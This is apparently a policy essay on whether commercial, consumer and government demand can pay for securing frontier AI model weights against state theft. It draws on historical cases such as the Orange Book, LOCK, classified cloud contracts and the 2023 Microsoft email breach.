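Cautious buyers may also use AI less, without putting any pressure on the supplier. In February 2026 Gertz and Kilcrease interviewed employees of energy and finance companies, which might be expected to ask about weights more than most. They concluded that legal and cybersecurity teams may prohibit AI or limit it to a few low-risk tasks. This is a sensible way for a bank to protect itself, but a bank that keeps the model away from its payment systems has less to lose if something goes wrong with the model, and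 so even less reason to pay the developer for better security.

Some companies might go further and bring AI in-house to control their data and depend less on suppliers. Gertz and Kilcrease think that large businesses may accept a less capable model in return. They would be making that sacrifice to protect their own information, so it isn't evidence of demand for protecting the weights. The model may well be an open-weight one, which anyone can already download. An analysis cited in the paper gives open-weight models about 30% of the market, half the share they had of American requests on OpenRouter.

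Even buyers who want a safer product have trouble identifying one. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and the tests it went through, but Gertz and Kilcrease found that these differ from company to company and seem to be written for technical specialists. They recommend better disclosure, clearer liability rules, and independent bodies that could certify AI products. Buyers can learn even less about weight security, because laboratories don't publish their security level (SL). A trustworthy certificate would let a defense contractor choose the laboratory with the best-protected weights, but it would be of little use to a retailer that has nothing to lose if the weights are stolen.

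Insuring buyers would also do little to encourage the protection of weights. Some large insurers have started to exclude AI from their general liability policies because they can't work out how big the risks are, and specialized AI insurance is still rare. Gertz and Kilcrease hope that a better-developed market would offer lower premiums to companies that behave safely. But a theft of weights would seldom lead the retailer to make a claim, so the retailer's insurer would have little reason to care about it. The laboratory's insurer would have much more reason to check how well the laboratory guards the weights, if the policy covered such a theft.

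Gertz and Kilcrease discuss stronger physical and digital security for data centers, but as a condition the US government should impose on foreign buyers of American AI infrastructure. They also warn that a model a company keeps for its own use, which is not subject to customers' demands, could leak and harm national security.

### Security that customers pay for without asking

Customers often pay for things they never asked for. One example is safety guardrails, the systems that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Gertz and Kilcrease cite reports that guardrails account for 5% to 16% of the computing cost of running leading models. Much of the benefit goes to people other than the customer, but developers build guardrails anyway and recover what they can of the cost through their ordinary prices.

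Weight security could be financed in the same way. In the invented example of a $2 billion security program, the developer had to raise another $1.55 billion a year from its customers. That would be about 2.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. According to Gertz and Kilcrease, open-weight models cost roughly 90% less to use than equivalent closed ones. A business that already pays about ten times as much for a closed model seems unlikely to leave over a 2% price increase.

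But it could move to another closed-weight laboratory that didn't add the 2%. Gertz and Kilcrease similarly argue that companies are less willing to spend on safety in general if their competitors don't. Guardrails also have a commercial advantage over weight security, because a chatbot helping someone commit a crime may be in the news the next day, while a theft of weights may never become public.

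The comparison also leaves out delay. Customers might not notice a price increase that covered a program costing 2% of revenue, but they would notice if the program put the laboratory's next model six months behind its rivals'. Gertz and Kilcrease write that a leading model typically has only a few months before a better closed model, or a comparable open-weight one, appears. Customers who will tolerate a slightly higher price may not wait six months for a new model. Their demand for the newest model may therefore matter more than their weak demand for security.

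### What consumers can be expected to pay for

Gertz and Kilcrease expect much less from consumers. A chatbot user may worry that hackers will steal personal information, but is less likely to worry that the product adds to cyber risks for everyone. The researchers compare this with home internet routers. A hacked router can endanger other people's networks as well as its owner's data, and the owner has little reason to reduce the wider danger.

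The comparison with routers is apt because poor security harms strangers in both cases. But a public-spirited owner could buy a more secure router, while a subscriber cannot buy better-protected weights because all of a laboratory's subscribers share the same ones.

The protections OpenAI advertises to individuals include privacy settings, a choice about whether it may train on their conversations, data deletion, and stronger sign-in. These all protect the user's own account and information.

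Even that may not be worth much to many users. Citing older research on online privacy, Gertz and Kilcrease argue that consumers put little value on knowing how companies use their data or on reading the terms they agree to. People who don't protect their own data probably wouldn't pay much to protect strangers from a foreign state. Still, how people treat their own privacy is an imperfect guide to how much they care about others. People give to charity, and some might pay more for a chatbot if they thought it made the world safer, even though they could let others pay for it.

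The way companies earn money from consumers is another obstacle. Consumer products typically rely on advertising or small subscriptions, so companies do best by attracting as many users as possible and keeping them engaged. A person who uses a free chatbot can't agree to pay more for better security. Their only way to object to poor security is to stop using the chatbot, and they would first have to know about the problem.

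A Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026 found that Americans were using AI more even as their views of it became more negative, and that 70% expected it to reduce job opportunities. In an NBC News poll from the same month, which Gertz and Kilcrease cite, 57% said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite. These questions were about AI in general, so they don't show how many people would want better protection for model weights.

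People can distrust AI and keep using it without being hypocritical. A user who gives up a useful chatbot loses its benefits and barely affects the company, while a law would apply to every company at once. Someone could therefore refuse to pay an extra dollar for security and still vote for a rule that raised everyone's price by a dollar. Polls like these may be better evidence of support for regulation than of what people will buy, and even that support may not change policy. Gertz and Kilcrease point out that Americans have had a mostly negative view of social media companies for years without any substantial change in how the government regulates them.

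## How defense and intelligence customers obtain high-assurance security

For decades, defense and intelligence agencies have paid for protection against capable states. They want high assurance, meaning strong evidence, such as formal proof or independent evaluation, that a system resists skilled attackers. They pay because, unlike most buyers of frontier models, they bear the loss if an adversary succeeds. For example, an intelligence agency whose secrets leak may lose the source that provided them.

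Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, explained from a supplier's perspective why these customers want high assurance. A leak can make an extremely expensive intelligence-collection system useless. Anyone who sets up a computer that leaks classified data also risks serious legal penalties, and Smith had heard defense officials call such computers "felony boxes". The officials who choose the computer therefore have a personal reason to be careful.

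Weak security also cost the military money when nobody stole anything. In 1972 a study for the US Air Force concluded that no existing computer could safely hold information that some of its users lacked the clearance to see. The resulting inefficiencies cost the Air Force $100 million a year, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), MacKenzie and Pottinger's history of military computer security. The study proposed an $8 million research program, which would have paid for itself by cutting one year's losses by 8%. Businesses get no comparable saving from better-protected weights.

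### From threat assessment to contract price

The process starts with working out what an attacker could do. In 1967 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force on securing computers that several people use at once. That year Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a conference that designers of such computers had to treat the programs running on them as hostile. The task force reported in 1970, but the Air Force officer who ordered the 1972 study thought its report offered almost no solutions. By then, teams that tried to break into existing systems had succeeded every time.

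The next step is a written requirement. The 1972 study called for a small "security kernel" that would check a program's every attempt to reach data against a list of what the program may do. The government later published general criteria for secure computers, known as the Orange Book. Suppliers can misread such criteria, so the team that built LOCK, the operating system in Smith's study, first wrote an annotated version and found ambiguities that could have led to security flaws.

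If no product meets the requirement, the agency pays a company to develop one or to modify a commercial product. Independent evaluators then examine the product. A government authority separately decides whether to accredit the system, which means accepting it for a stated class of information. An agency can't put classified information on a system without accreditation, so a supplier whose system is not accredited may have nothing to sell. Inspectors can also return during the contract.

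The supplier recovers its security costs through the contract price. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, it generally bills the government for them, including a share of overheads such as guards and vaults. Under a fixed-price contract, it has to include them in its bid. Every bidder has to meet the same security requirement, so a supplier doesn't lose the contract to a cheaper rival that skipped it. This spares suppliers the competitive disadvantage that an AI developer faces if it spends more on security than its rivals.

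### NSA-certified encryption equipment

The NSA has the most control over the devices that encrypt classified information. The official 2015 definition, given in NIST's *NSA approved product*, requires the NSA to certify the equipment and the developer to follow the NSA's established processes and use algorithms the NSA has approved. Suppliers often call such a device a Type 1 product. CNSS, the committee that sets policy for the government's national security systems, noted that security staff look for this label because it means NSA approval.

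The NSA sets the requirements for high-assurance equipment and checks that products meet them. It has traditionally paid for development too, through ordinary procurement contracts. NSA's *Certified Product Sales and Support* describes an alternative intended to make more products available with little use of the agency's own resources. Under another arrangement, a company already making a device for the NSA could produce extra units and sell them directly, typically to government agencies and their contractors. There seems to be no official figure for the market's size, but it is small by design because ordinary businesses normally can't buy the equipment.

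Certification is slow. Davis (2019), in *Protecting top-secret data with NSA-approved COTS encryption*, called the evaluation rigorous and "often very lengthy". Davis worked for Curtiss-Wright, a supplier with an interest in promoting a quicker route, but the NSA has also moved toward one. Its Commercial Solutions for Classified program protects classified data with layers of properly configured commercial products, so that a flaw in one layer need not expose the data. The NSA publishes specifications for the complete solutions and works with industry, academia and other agencies on requirements for the individual products. According to the NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, agency policy makes this program the first option to consider because government customers increasingly want the latest commercial technology immediately.

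The checks on commercial products involve more organizations. Approved laboratories evaluate each product, and an NSA-run partnership validates their results, certifies the product and adds it to a public list, according to DoD OIG (2025), the Pentagon's inspector general. Department heads must choose from that list when they buy commercial products to protect national security systems. Vendors generally pay for the evaluation and can spread the cost over sales to other customers. The NSA can therefore get a certain level of security from mass-market products, but it has to combine them into something stronger and approve the combination.

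### Facilities cleared for classified work

A company that needs classified information to carry out a contract has to protect it on its own premises. The Department of Defense set the rules in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), which is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply from the preparation of a bid until after the contract ends. An employee may see classified information only if the government has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their job. A vault has to meet a federal construction standard and have the overseeing agency's approval.

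The Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence share oversight of contractor security. A provision reproduced in eCFR requires contractors to apply the rules at every cleared facility and cooperate with official reviews. Contractors usually pay for vaults, guards and security staff up front and recover the cost through their prices. This security has no separate market size because it is a condition of entry to the whole market for classified contracts.

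The rules protect the government's information but mostly do not cover a contractor's own property. DCSA's *The NISPOM Rule*, from the agency that oversees most defense contractors, states that when a classified contract ends, a company must return everything the government provided and anything it owes the government. An AI laboratory could therefore have a cleared facility and still keep its commercial weights in an ordinary data center, unless the government classified the weights or added a requirement to the contract.

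Building a facility for classified computing is expensive enough that contractors may prefer to rent one. In June 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened its cloud regions for Secret military information to cleared contractors, according to MeriTalk's *AWS Unveils Classified Cloud for Defense Contractors, New Funding Initiatives*. AWS's main selling point was that contractors would no longer have to build or maintain classified systems themselves. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which provides the Pentagon's computing services, authorized the new service for Secret information. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman was the first contractor to use it, and AWS offered up to $20 million in credits to attract others.

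### Classified cloud regions

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was an early customer for this kind of cloud. In 2012 it sought an established cloud company to build a "custom clone" of the company's public cloud, as the judge described it in *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States* (Wheeler, 2013). The supplier would run this copy on government premises, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), the Government Accountability Office's decision on a losing bidder's complaint. The CIA wrote the specification and guaranteed Amazon at least $25 million for the first year of service. It didn't have to pay for the invention of cloud computing, because Amazon's commercial customers had already paid for it.

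The contracts have grown considerably since then:

| Contract | Suppliers | Stated value | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, C2S (2013) | Amazon | Up to $600 million in the base period | 10 years |
| CIA, C2E (2020) | Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle | "Tens of billions" of dollars | 15 years |
| Pentagon, JWCC (2022) | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle | Up to $9 billion | 10 years |
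| Pentagon, JWCC UCM Core (bids due October 2026) | Open to large US cloud companies | Up to $21.6 billion | 10 years |

These values are limits or forecasts, and agencies may spend much less. The figure for C2E comes from a 2019 CIA briefing to industry (Bloomberg Government, *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal*). The CIA declined to give a value when it made the awards (C4ISRNET, *CIA awards intel community's cloud contract to several vendors*, 2020). Agencies had placed more than $3.9 billion of orders under JWCC by June 2026 (MeriTalk, *DISA Rebrands JWCC Next as Unified Cloud Marketplace*). JWCC's successor will cover everything from unclassified data to the most restricted intelligence, and its requirements include encryption, monitoring and control of supply chain risks (Edwards, *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, 2026).

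The CIA scored security as pass or fail when it compared bids from Amazon and IBM. Both passed, so security didn't decide the choice between them. The CIA chose Amazon, at an evaluated price of $148.1 million against IBM's $93.9 million, because it preferred Amazon's technology and thought more people would adopt it. Pass-or-fail scoring makes every bidder meet the minimum but gives none a reason to exceed it. An agency that used it to get security against state attackers from an AI developer would have to set the minimum at that level.

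Amazon also persuaded the CIA to soften one of its security terms. The original contract required the supplier to certify that it would try to keep all the software it provided free of viruses, and Amazon had the clause limited to software it had developed itself. GAO considered this a material change that the CIA should have offered to every bidder, but Wheeler agreed with the CIA that the clause was redundant and let the award stand. The concession was minor, but the CIA made it to a supplier with a large business elsewhere, and a frontier developer would negotiate from the same position.

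### What assurance cost on LOCK

LOCK was an attempt to build an operating system that could hold information at several classification levels without leaking it between them. Honeywell began the work for the NSA in 1987, and its spinoff, Secure Computing, continued it. By 1992, development had cost about $23 million. Smith worked for Secure Computing, but his data are unusually good for a company's account of its own project, because staff recorded their hours against more than 300 tasks and government auditors checked the system.

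He sorted the hours spent on software into ordinary work and the additional tasks that high assurance required. For the security-critical code, these tasks included writing a mathematical model of the security policy and a formal description of the design, then proving that the two agreed. The proofs didn't cover the source code, although the team matched part of the code to the design. The software for encrypting stored data had to meet different government requirements, which relied on detailed design documents.

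| LOCK software | Ordinary hours | Assurance hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-critical code | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Everything else | 83,290 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

Assurance therefore took about a fifth of all the hours and added 26% to the labor of producing the software. In 1967 Peters had guessed that a properly designed control program would cost at most 10% more than a minimally acceptable one. The table excludes hardware, program management, and a formal evaluation at the highest Orange Book level, which Secure Computing skipped because the risk of expensive revisions was too great. But the 58% is probably somewhat too high, because Smith couldn't assign shared costs such as testing to individual parts of the system.

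The money did reduce the kind of flaws the proofs covered. Formal methods found 68% of the flaws that the team detected in how LOCK separated levels of classification. But LOCK was too unreliable for serious use until Secure Computing turned it into the Standard Mail Guard, a device that passes email between secret and less sensitive networks. That took another two years and about $9 million. In a 90-day study of the mail guard, only 12% of the flaws involved the separation of levels, and the assurance team found 19% of all flaws. At first the proofs didn't cover the mail guard's main job, because its software had permission to bypass the separation.

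A company with Anthropic's revenue could afford a 26% increase in software labor, but high assurance for frontier AI systems could add much more than that. LOCK's designers kept the security-critical part to about 116,000 lines of code, fewer than 1,000 of which ran with the processor's full privileges. The systems that train and serve frontier models are probably far harder to reduce to that size. This supports Thiergart's view that these systems would have to become radically simpler.

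### Where the process fails

LOCK's timing was a bigger problem than its labor costs. It was designed for shared computers and text terminals, which personal computers and networks had replaced by 1991. Smith called LOCK "a solution looking for a problem". The first mail guard went into operation in 1994, seven years after the program began. Since a leading AI model typically stays ahead for only a few months, even a one-year evaluation could leave an agency with an outdated model.

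Few companies are willing to supply such a demanding customer. Only three systems completed an evaluation at the highest Orange Book level, according to Smith, and none found a market beyond a narrow group of defense customers. They were expensive, and they didn't work with the programming interfaces that developers knew. Secure versions of ordinary operating systems also generally cost more and ran more slowly than the standard versions. LOCK largely avoided the slowdown by using a separate processor for security decisions, and it ran at 97% of the speed of a comparable commercial system.

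The cloud market has had the same trouble finding suppliers. In 2020, seven years after the CIA chose Amazon, Amazon was still the only cloud company with all the approvals needed to hold data up to top secret, according to Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020). The government has since tried to use more suppliers. The Department of the Navy placed JWCC orders with all four suppliers in June 2026, partly so that they would compete on price. Wakeman (2026) reported in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* that DISA wanted to bring in suppliers beyond those four. However, the $21.6 billion contract is open only to very large cloud companies, and smaller ones will have to wait for later contracts under the same program.

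Security requirements also don't prevent every breach. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had a security clearance and worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, took many classified NSA documents and gave them to journalists. He already had legitimate access to the NSA's systems, just as many engineers at an AI laboratory have legitimate access to its model weights. Contractors also sometimes overstate their security, and the Justice Department has reached settlements with several of them over it.

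### What could carry over to a product with millions of other customers

The government could have LOCK built to its own specification because it was paying for the whole project and needed no other buyers. Doing the same with a frontier model would cost far more. A developer spends billions of dollars on training and computing and needs commercial customers to cover most of that. An agency that asked for a separate model, built under secret conditions from the start, would lose the benefit of those customers' money and the steady improvements that commercial competition brings.

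The government's power to forbid unapproved products also normally covers only its own purchases. A department can tell its staff to buy only from the certified list, but it can't normally impose the list on a retailer. A developer that finds the requirement too burdensome can give up the government's business and keep its other customers. The makers of Type 1 equipment don't have that option for that equipment.

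The CIA's approach of buying a separate, modified copy would be much easier to repeat, and agencies already run frontier models on classified networks. But this approach protects model weights less well than it protects the CIA's secrets. The CIA keeps its secrets in the classified cloud and leaves no second copy in Amazon's public cloud, while a developer that supplies a model to an enclave still has the same weights, or nearly the same, on the machines that serve its other customers. A state that wants the weights can attack those machines instead. The agency's own prompts and documents would remain safe, so it could be satisfied with a purchase that did little to prevent the theft of the model.

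Most of the steps don't require a single buyer. A government could commission a threat assessment of a laboratory's main systems, publish requirements for them and send in inspectors, even if millions of other people use the model. The certified list of commercial products already works this way. Government-funded engineering can also be reused in commercial products. Secure Computing built Sidewinder, a commercial firewall it announced in 1994, on essentially the same architecture as the mail guard, and the computer maker Digital Equipment used part of its unfinished high-security system in a commercial machine.

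Paying for security through the contract price is harder to transfer. If an agency made a developer secure the commercial copy as well, every other customer would get the protection for free. The agency might accept this because it cares about the national harm from a theft, but it would have to be a large customer. In the invented example of a $2 billion security program, the developer was short by $1.55 billion a year. The Pentagon's JWCC orders have averaged a little over $1 billion a year, and that money pays for computing and storage from four companies. Covering the shortfall at one AI developer would take more than the Pentagon has been spending on the entire contract.

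## When the US government relied on the mass market for high security

A government that can't cover the cost of a secure product alone can try to get commercial customers to share the cost. The US Department of Defense tried this with computers from the late 1970s. It published the Orange Book, a scale for rating the security of commercial products, and officials expected manufacturers to seek higher ratings over time because customers would pay for them. Many products earned ratings near the bottom of the scale, but very few earned one near the top, and the companies that aimed there tended to lose money or give up.

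### Why the Pentagon turned to commercial products

The Air Force's 1972 study assumed that the government would pay for research, write specifications and invite bids from capable suppliers. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Steven Lipner (2015) found it surprising that the study did not discuss the commercial computer industry, which sold to a broad market and treated the government's wishes as only one consideration. Lipner worked on the Air Force's early projects, reviewed the Orange Book before publication, and later managed a high-security project at the computer maker Digital Equipment.

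The government's own projects were also short of money. The most ambitious would have rebuilt Multics, an operating system that many people could use at once, around a small security kernel. Some senior Air Force officials believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving, so the project never got its full funding, and it ended in 1976.

Steve Walker, who joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978, pushed for the government to publish security criteria that manufacturers would meet in the products they sold to everyone. In an interview for MacKenzie and Pottinger, he contrasted this with the NSA's usual practice of writing a contract, getting security clearances for a company's staff and telling them exactly what to do. The DoD Computer Security Initiative carried out this strategy and, according to its papers, aimed to use commercially developed secure systems whenever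 possible. Manufacturers also preferred this approach because evaluation would interfere less with their products than a government specification would. In 1981 the Pentagon set up a center within the NSA, later called the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), to evaluate the products.

### The classes from D to A1

The NCSC published the Orange Book in August 1983. While drafting it, officials had real or planned systems in mind for each class:

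| Class | Main requirement | Example from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None | Any unevaluated product |
| C1 | Users can control who reads their files | Unix |
| C2 | Tighter control of access, with records of what users do | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes |
| B1 | Classification labels, with access rules that users can't override | A modified Honeywell mainframe system |
| B2 | A formal model of the security policy | Multics, as modified for the Pentagon |
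| B3 | A convincing argument that the specification fits the model | The unfinished version of Multics |
| A1 | Proof, using approved software tools, that the specification fits the model | SCOMP, a secure Honeywell communications computer |

The biggest change in what users could do came between C2 and B1. A C2 system let an officer share a secret file with a colleague who had no clearance. A B1 system blocked this, and also stopped programs from copying the secret into a file the colleague could read. The classes above B1 mostly required better evidence that these mandatory controls worked.

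The Orange Book expected manufacturers to get their existing products rated C2, add mandatory controls to reach B1, and then build new systems for B2 and above. NCSC staff called B1 "training wheels". They assumed that banks and other businesses would want mandatory controls too, which would give manufacturers a market far larger than the Pentagon.

### The count in 1990

Seven years later, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had passed at B2 or above, according to Lipner. A secure network product had also passed at B2. Three products had reached B1, and the NCSC had completed 12 evaluations at C2, some for new versions of the same product.

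Evaluation was harder than manufacturers had expected. IBM's RACF, one of the mainframe add-ons that officials had named as a C2 example, was rated only C1 in 1984. People at the time said this was because RACF did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought that fixing this would slow the system too much, although a competing product provided this protection and passed. By the mid-1980s, evaluators were also asking for detailed design documents at C2 and B1, which went beyond the published requirements. Manufacturers hired people to write documents that only the evaluators would use.

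Mandatory controls were also a poor fit for most customers. Banks cared more about preventing someone from altering a record than about keeping it secret, and they had no system of clearances for the controls to enforce. Even the military had trouble with them. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a secure message system based on the standard model and found it almost unusable for email at several classification levels. Demand was therefore low partly because customers did not want these particular features, and those who rejected them might still have paid for security that suited their work.

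But the government also failed to buy what it had asked for. One participant told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would put strong security requirements in a request for bids and then waive or weaken them. An agency that insisted on a highly rated system paid more for an older design, because the evaluation alone could take years. Each agency that bought a cheaper system instead left fewer buyers to share the cost of the secure one, which raised the secure system's price further.

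### Digital Equipment's VAX security kernel

The best-documented attempt to reach A1 with a mainstream commercial computer was Digital Equipment's security kernel for the VAX, its main line of machines. The kernel was a secure layer underneath an ordinary operating system, so customers could keep much of their existing software. The company had the idea in 1981 and a working prototype by 1984, but full field tests began only in late 1989. Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990, although the tests had gone well and the engineers were confident that it could earn an A1 rating.

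Lipner, the manager responsible, blamed an insufficient market. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that cancelling the kernel was a better business decision than shipping a product that would lose money. In their 1991 retrospective, the engineers Paul Karger, Mary Ellen Zurko and three colleagues reported "many interested potential customers".

The two accounts are compatible, because a customer can be interested without placing an order. Lipner needed enough orders, at a high enough price, to pay for the remaining work. Neither side was neutral, since Lipner had made the decision and the engineers had spent years on the product. The kernel never went on sale, so nobody found out how many interested customers would have bought it.

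Lipner's account includes several other causes. By 1989 the VAX model the kernel ran on was slow and expensive next to Digital's newest machines. To save time, the engineers had left out support for Ethernet, the common way of connecting computers in an office, and potential users complained. Customers had also been moving from large shared computers to desktop workstations. Digital planned to fix these problems, but it was not convinced that sales would ever repay the cost.

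The State Department also shrank the market by restricting exports of operating systems rated B3 or A1. Lipner thought this would have interfered with sales even to close NATO allies. The government restricted exports because secure computers in adversaries' hands make American spying harder, but this limited the same commercial sales through which it was asking companies to finance high security.

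Sales of Honeywell's SCOMP suggest that the VAX kernel would have struggled to find buyers even if it had been finished sooner and faced fewer export restrictions. SCOMP earned its A1 rating in 1985, four years before the VAX field tests, but the original version sold fewer than 30 units and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3, so the company dropped the formal proofs. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for personal computers, then stopped selling it and gave it to Walker's consulting company. Export rules and delay hurt the VAX kernel's prospects, but weak demand is the only explanation that fits all three products.

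In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Roger Schell wrote that most manufacturers would say the market would not pay for high assurance, while customers said nobody had offered it in a mainstream product. Both men had reason to defend the approach, since Karger had worked on the VAX kernel and Schell had commissioned the 1972 study and helped write the Orange Book. But the customers' complaint was fair. A buyer in 1990 could not get an up-to-date VAX with an A1 rating at any price. Sales of SCOMP show how many customers would accept an unfamiliar machine to get high security, which is a harsher test than whether they would pay somewhat more for a secure version of the computer they already wanted.

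### "C2 by '92"

In the late 1980s the NCSC lowered its sights. Its new slogan was "C2 by '92", and the policy behind it, which a government committee on information security issued in 1987, required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner gives figures for evaluations through 1998, which can be split at the end of 1990:

| Class | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
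|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | 4 | 24 |
| B2, B3 and A1 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 20 | 56 |

The policy worked at C2 because it required little that manufacturers were unwilling to do. They could add the features to their standard operating systems, sell the same version to everybody and spread the cost over all their customers. Once most had done so, an agency would have struggled to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 rating, whether or not its staff cared about the rule.

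Repeat evaluations of the same products account for part of the growth at B1 and in the higher classes. Honeywell's SCOMP line passed several more times in the 1990s, and Walker's company got the former IBM system through B2 twice, but no manufacturer started a new system aimed at B2 or above. The rule gave them no reason to, because agencies could satisfy it by buying C2 systems. Commercial customers did not want the mandatory controls that B1, the next class, required.

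Some defense customers kept buying a more secure product. In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a specification for workstations with B1 features and a few from higher classes. The agency later abandoned the project, but according to Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996), companies were still improving these machines and selling them to the Defense Department. The companies also saw signs of a civilian market. Buyers with a specific need could therefore support a specialized product without making it the standard one.

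Rules probably mattered outside defense as well. A National Academies report cited a market analyst who found that most sales of add-on software for controlling access to mainframes went to organizations that federal or state regulations required to have such controls. IBM intended to bring its major operating systems up to B1 but was reluctant to go higher.

### Did the Orange Book raise the minimum?

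The best argument for the Orange Book is that most of the major manufacturers had their operating systems evaluated at C2, and C2 features such as individual control over files and records of users' actions are common today. Lipner accepts that the Orange Book made manufacturers more aware of security, but he leaves open whether they would have added the features anyway. He also doubts that the particular controls the evaluators insisted on were worth their cost. Businesses were connecting more people to shared computers throughout the period, so they would have needed passwords and file permissions even without the Pentagon's encouragement.

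A rating did not always describe the computer people used. In 1996 the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and with its floppy drives disabled. When independent researchers began to publish flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, it became clear that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. By 2014 the American successor to the NCSC had concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost. Lipner concludes that, overall, the negatives appear to outweigh the positives, and he thinks the government was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products.

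The NSA's own magazine, *Tech Trend Notes*, similarly reported in 2000 that the move to commercial products had seriously eroded the agency's ability to protect national security information. According to Meushaw and Simard's *NetTop Eight Years Later*, the NSA's advisory board had warned in 1999 that ordinary commercial technology dominated the government's most sensitive systems, and it gave the agency's researchers a year to respond. The researchers combined a more secure operating system of their own with commercial software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. A single desktop could then handle secret and top secret work in separate compartments.

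The researchers had concluded that users would not pay more for higher assurance, so they looked for a product that would also appeal to businesses. NetTop did better than most secure systems at first. The NSA agreed to develop it for the US Central Command, which needed access to many allied networks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and was running out of space and power for separate computers. NetTop could save both, which gave the command a reason besides security to want it. But NetTop was still not widely used by 2008.

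The Air Force had earlier paid Honeywell to add mandatory access controls to Multics, and Honeywell included them in the standard product, so one customer paid for security that all of them received. Karger and Schell argue that this made the controls far more useful, because anyone who wrote software for Multics had to make it work with them. On other systems the controls were an expensive option, and many programmers didn't know they existed.

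### The theft of officials' email from Microsoft in 2023

Thirty years later, the government was buying much of its email from Microsoft as an online service that businesses worldwide also used. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which American officials link to China, read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the American ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

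The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and outside experts, published its investigation in 2024 as *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*. The hackers had obtained a digital key, created in 2016, that Microsoft used to sign proof of a user's identity. With it they could forge that proof and open a mailbox without a password. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for government and business accounts too. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused an outage, and it had no alert for old keys that were still active. Microsoft never established how the hackers got the key.

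The State Department paid for a more expensive license that included records of when someone opened an email, and its security staff had written their own alert to spot unusual access. The alert went off in June 2023, and the department told Microsoft, which had not noticed the intrusion. Customers with cheaper licenses did not get the same records, so they could not have found the hackers this way.

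But the department could not buy better protection for the signing key, because one key gave access to many customers' accounts and only Microsoft could protect it. The government had also approved Microsoft's service for use by federal agencies without catching the problem. The board concluded that the theft was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Other large cloud companies already had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, such as replacing keys automatically, so the government had not been asking for more than a commercial supplier could provide.

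Microsoft acted quickly once the theft was public. In July 2023 it promised to give the more detailed records to customers with cheaper licenses at no extra cost, and federal agencies began to get them in February 2024. It started a company-wide security program in November 2023 and later tied part of senior executives' pay to security. By September 2024 it reported that it was storing its signing keys in dedicated secure hardware and replacing them automatically. By its own count, the effort involved the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers. These measures reached commercial customers and agencies together, much as the Air Force's improvements to Multics had.

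The government changed less. The board had recommended allowing the office that approves cloud services to reopen an approval after a serious incident. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, who were then investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Agencies kept buying from Microsoft, and in September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the civilian government, announced a new agreement for discounts on Microsoft products.

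Microsoft's reforms still left an obvious risk in place. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that engineers in China were helping to maintain cloud systems for the Defense Department, supervised by American "digital escorts" who often lacked the skills to check their work. The Pentagon is one of the most security-conscious customers in the world and could have forbidden this in its contract. Microsoft ended the practice for the department within days of the report, so publicity had again worked faster than years of purchasing, as it had with the email records.

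### When the government is one customer among many

In both cases the government kept buying even when suppliers' security was inadequate. Agencies waived their requirements in the 1980s because the secure computers were old and expensive, and after 2023 replacing Microsoft would have been very disruptive. A supplier that expects a customer to keep buying anyway has little reason to meet an expensive demand, however large the customer. The C2 rule succeeded partly because nearly every manufacturer had a product that complied, so the government could enforce it and still have products to choose from.

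An agency that buys access to a frontier model is in a similar position to the State Department, because only the developer can protect the weights. But the State Department lost its own messages, so it had more reason to complain than an agency would have if a model's weights were stolen. The forged logins also left traces in customers' records, where a customer found them. An AI laboratory's customers would have no record of someone copying the weights, so a theft might never be discovered and embarrass the laboratory into improving its security.

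Other differences make the problem easier for frontier AI. Mandatory controls got in the way of people's work, but chatbot users would not notice most of the measures that protect a model's weights unless these slowed the service or delayed the next model. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and they run them centrally, so a government would not have to persuade a whole industry or replace machines in thousands of offices.

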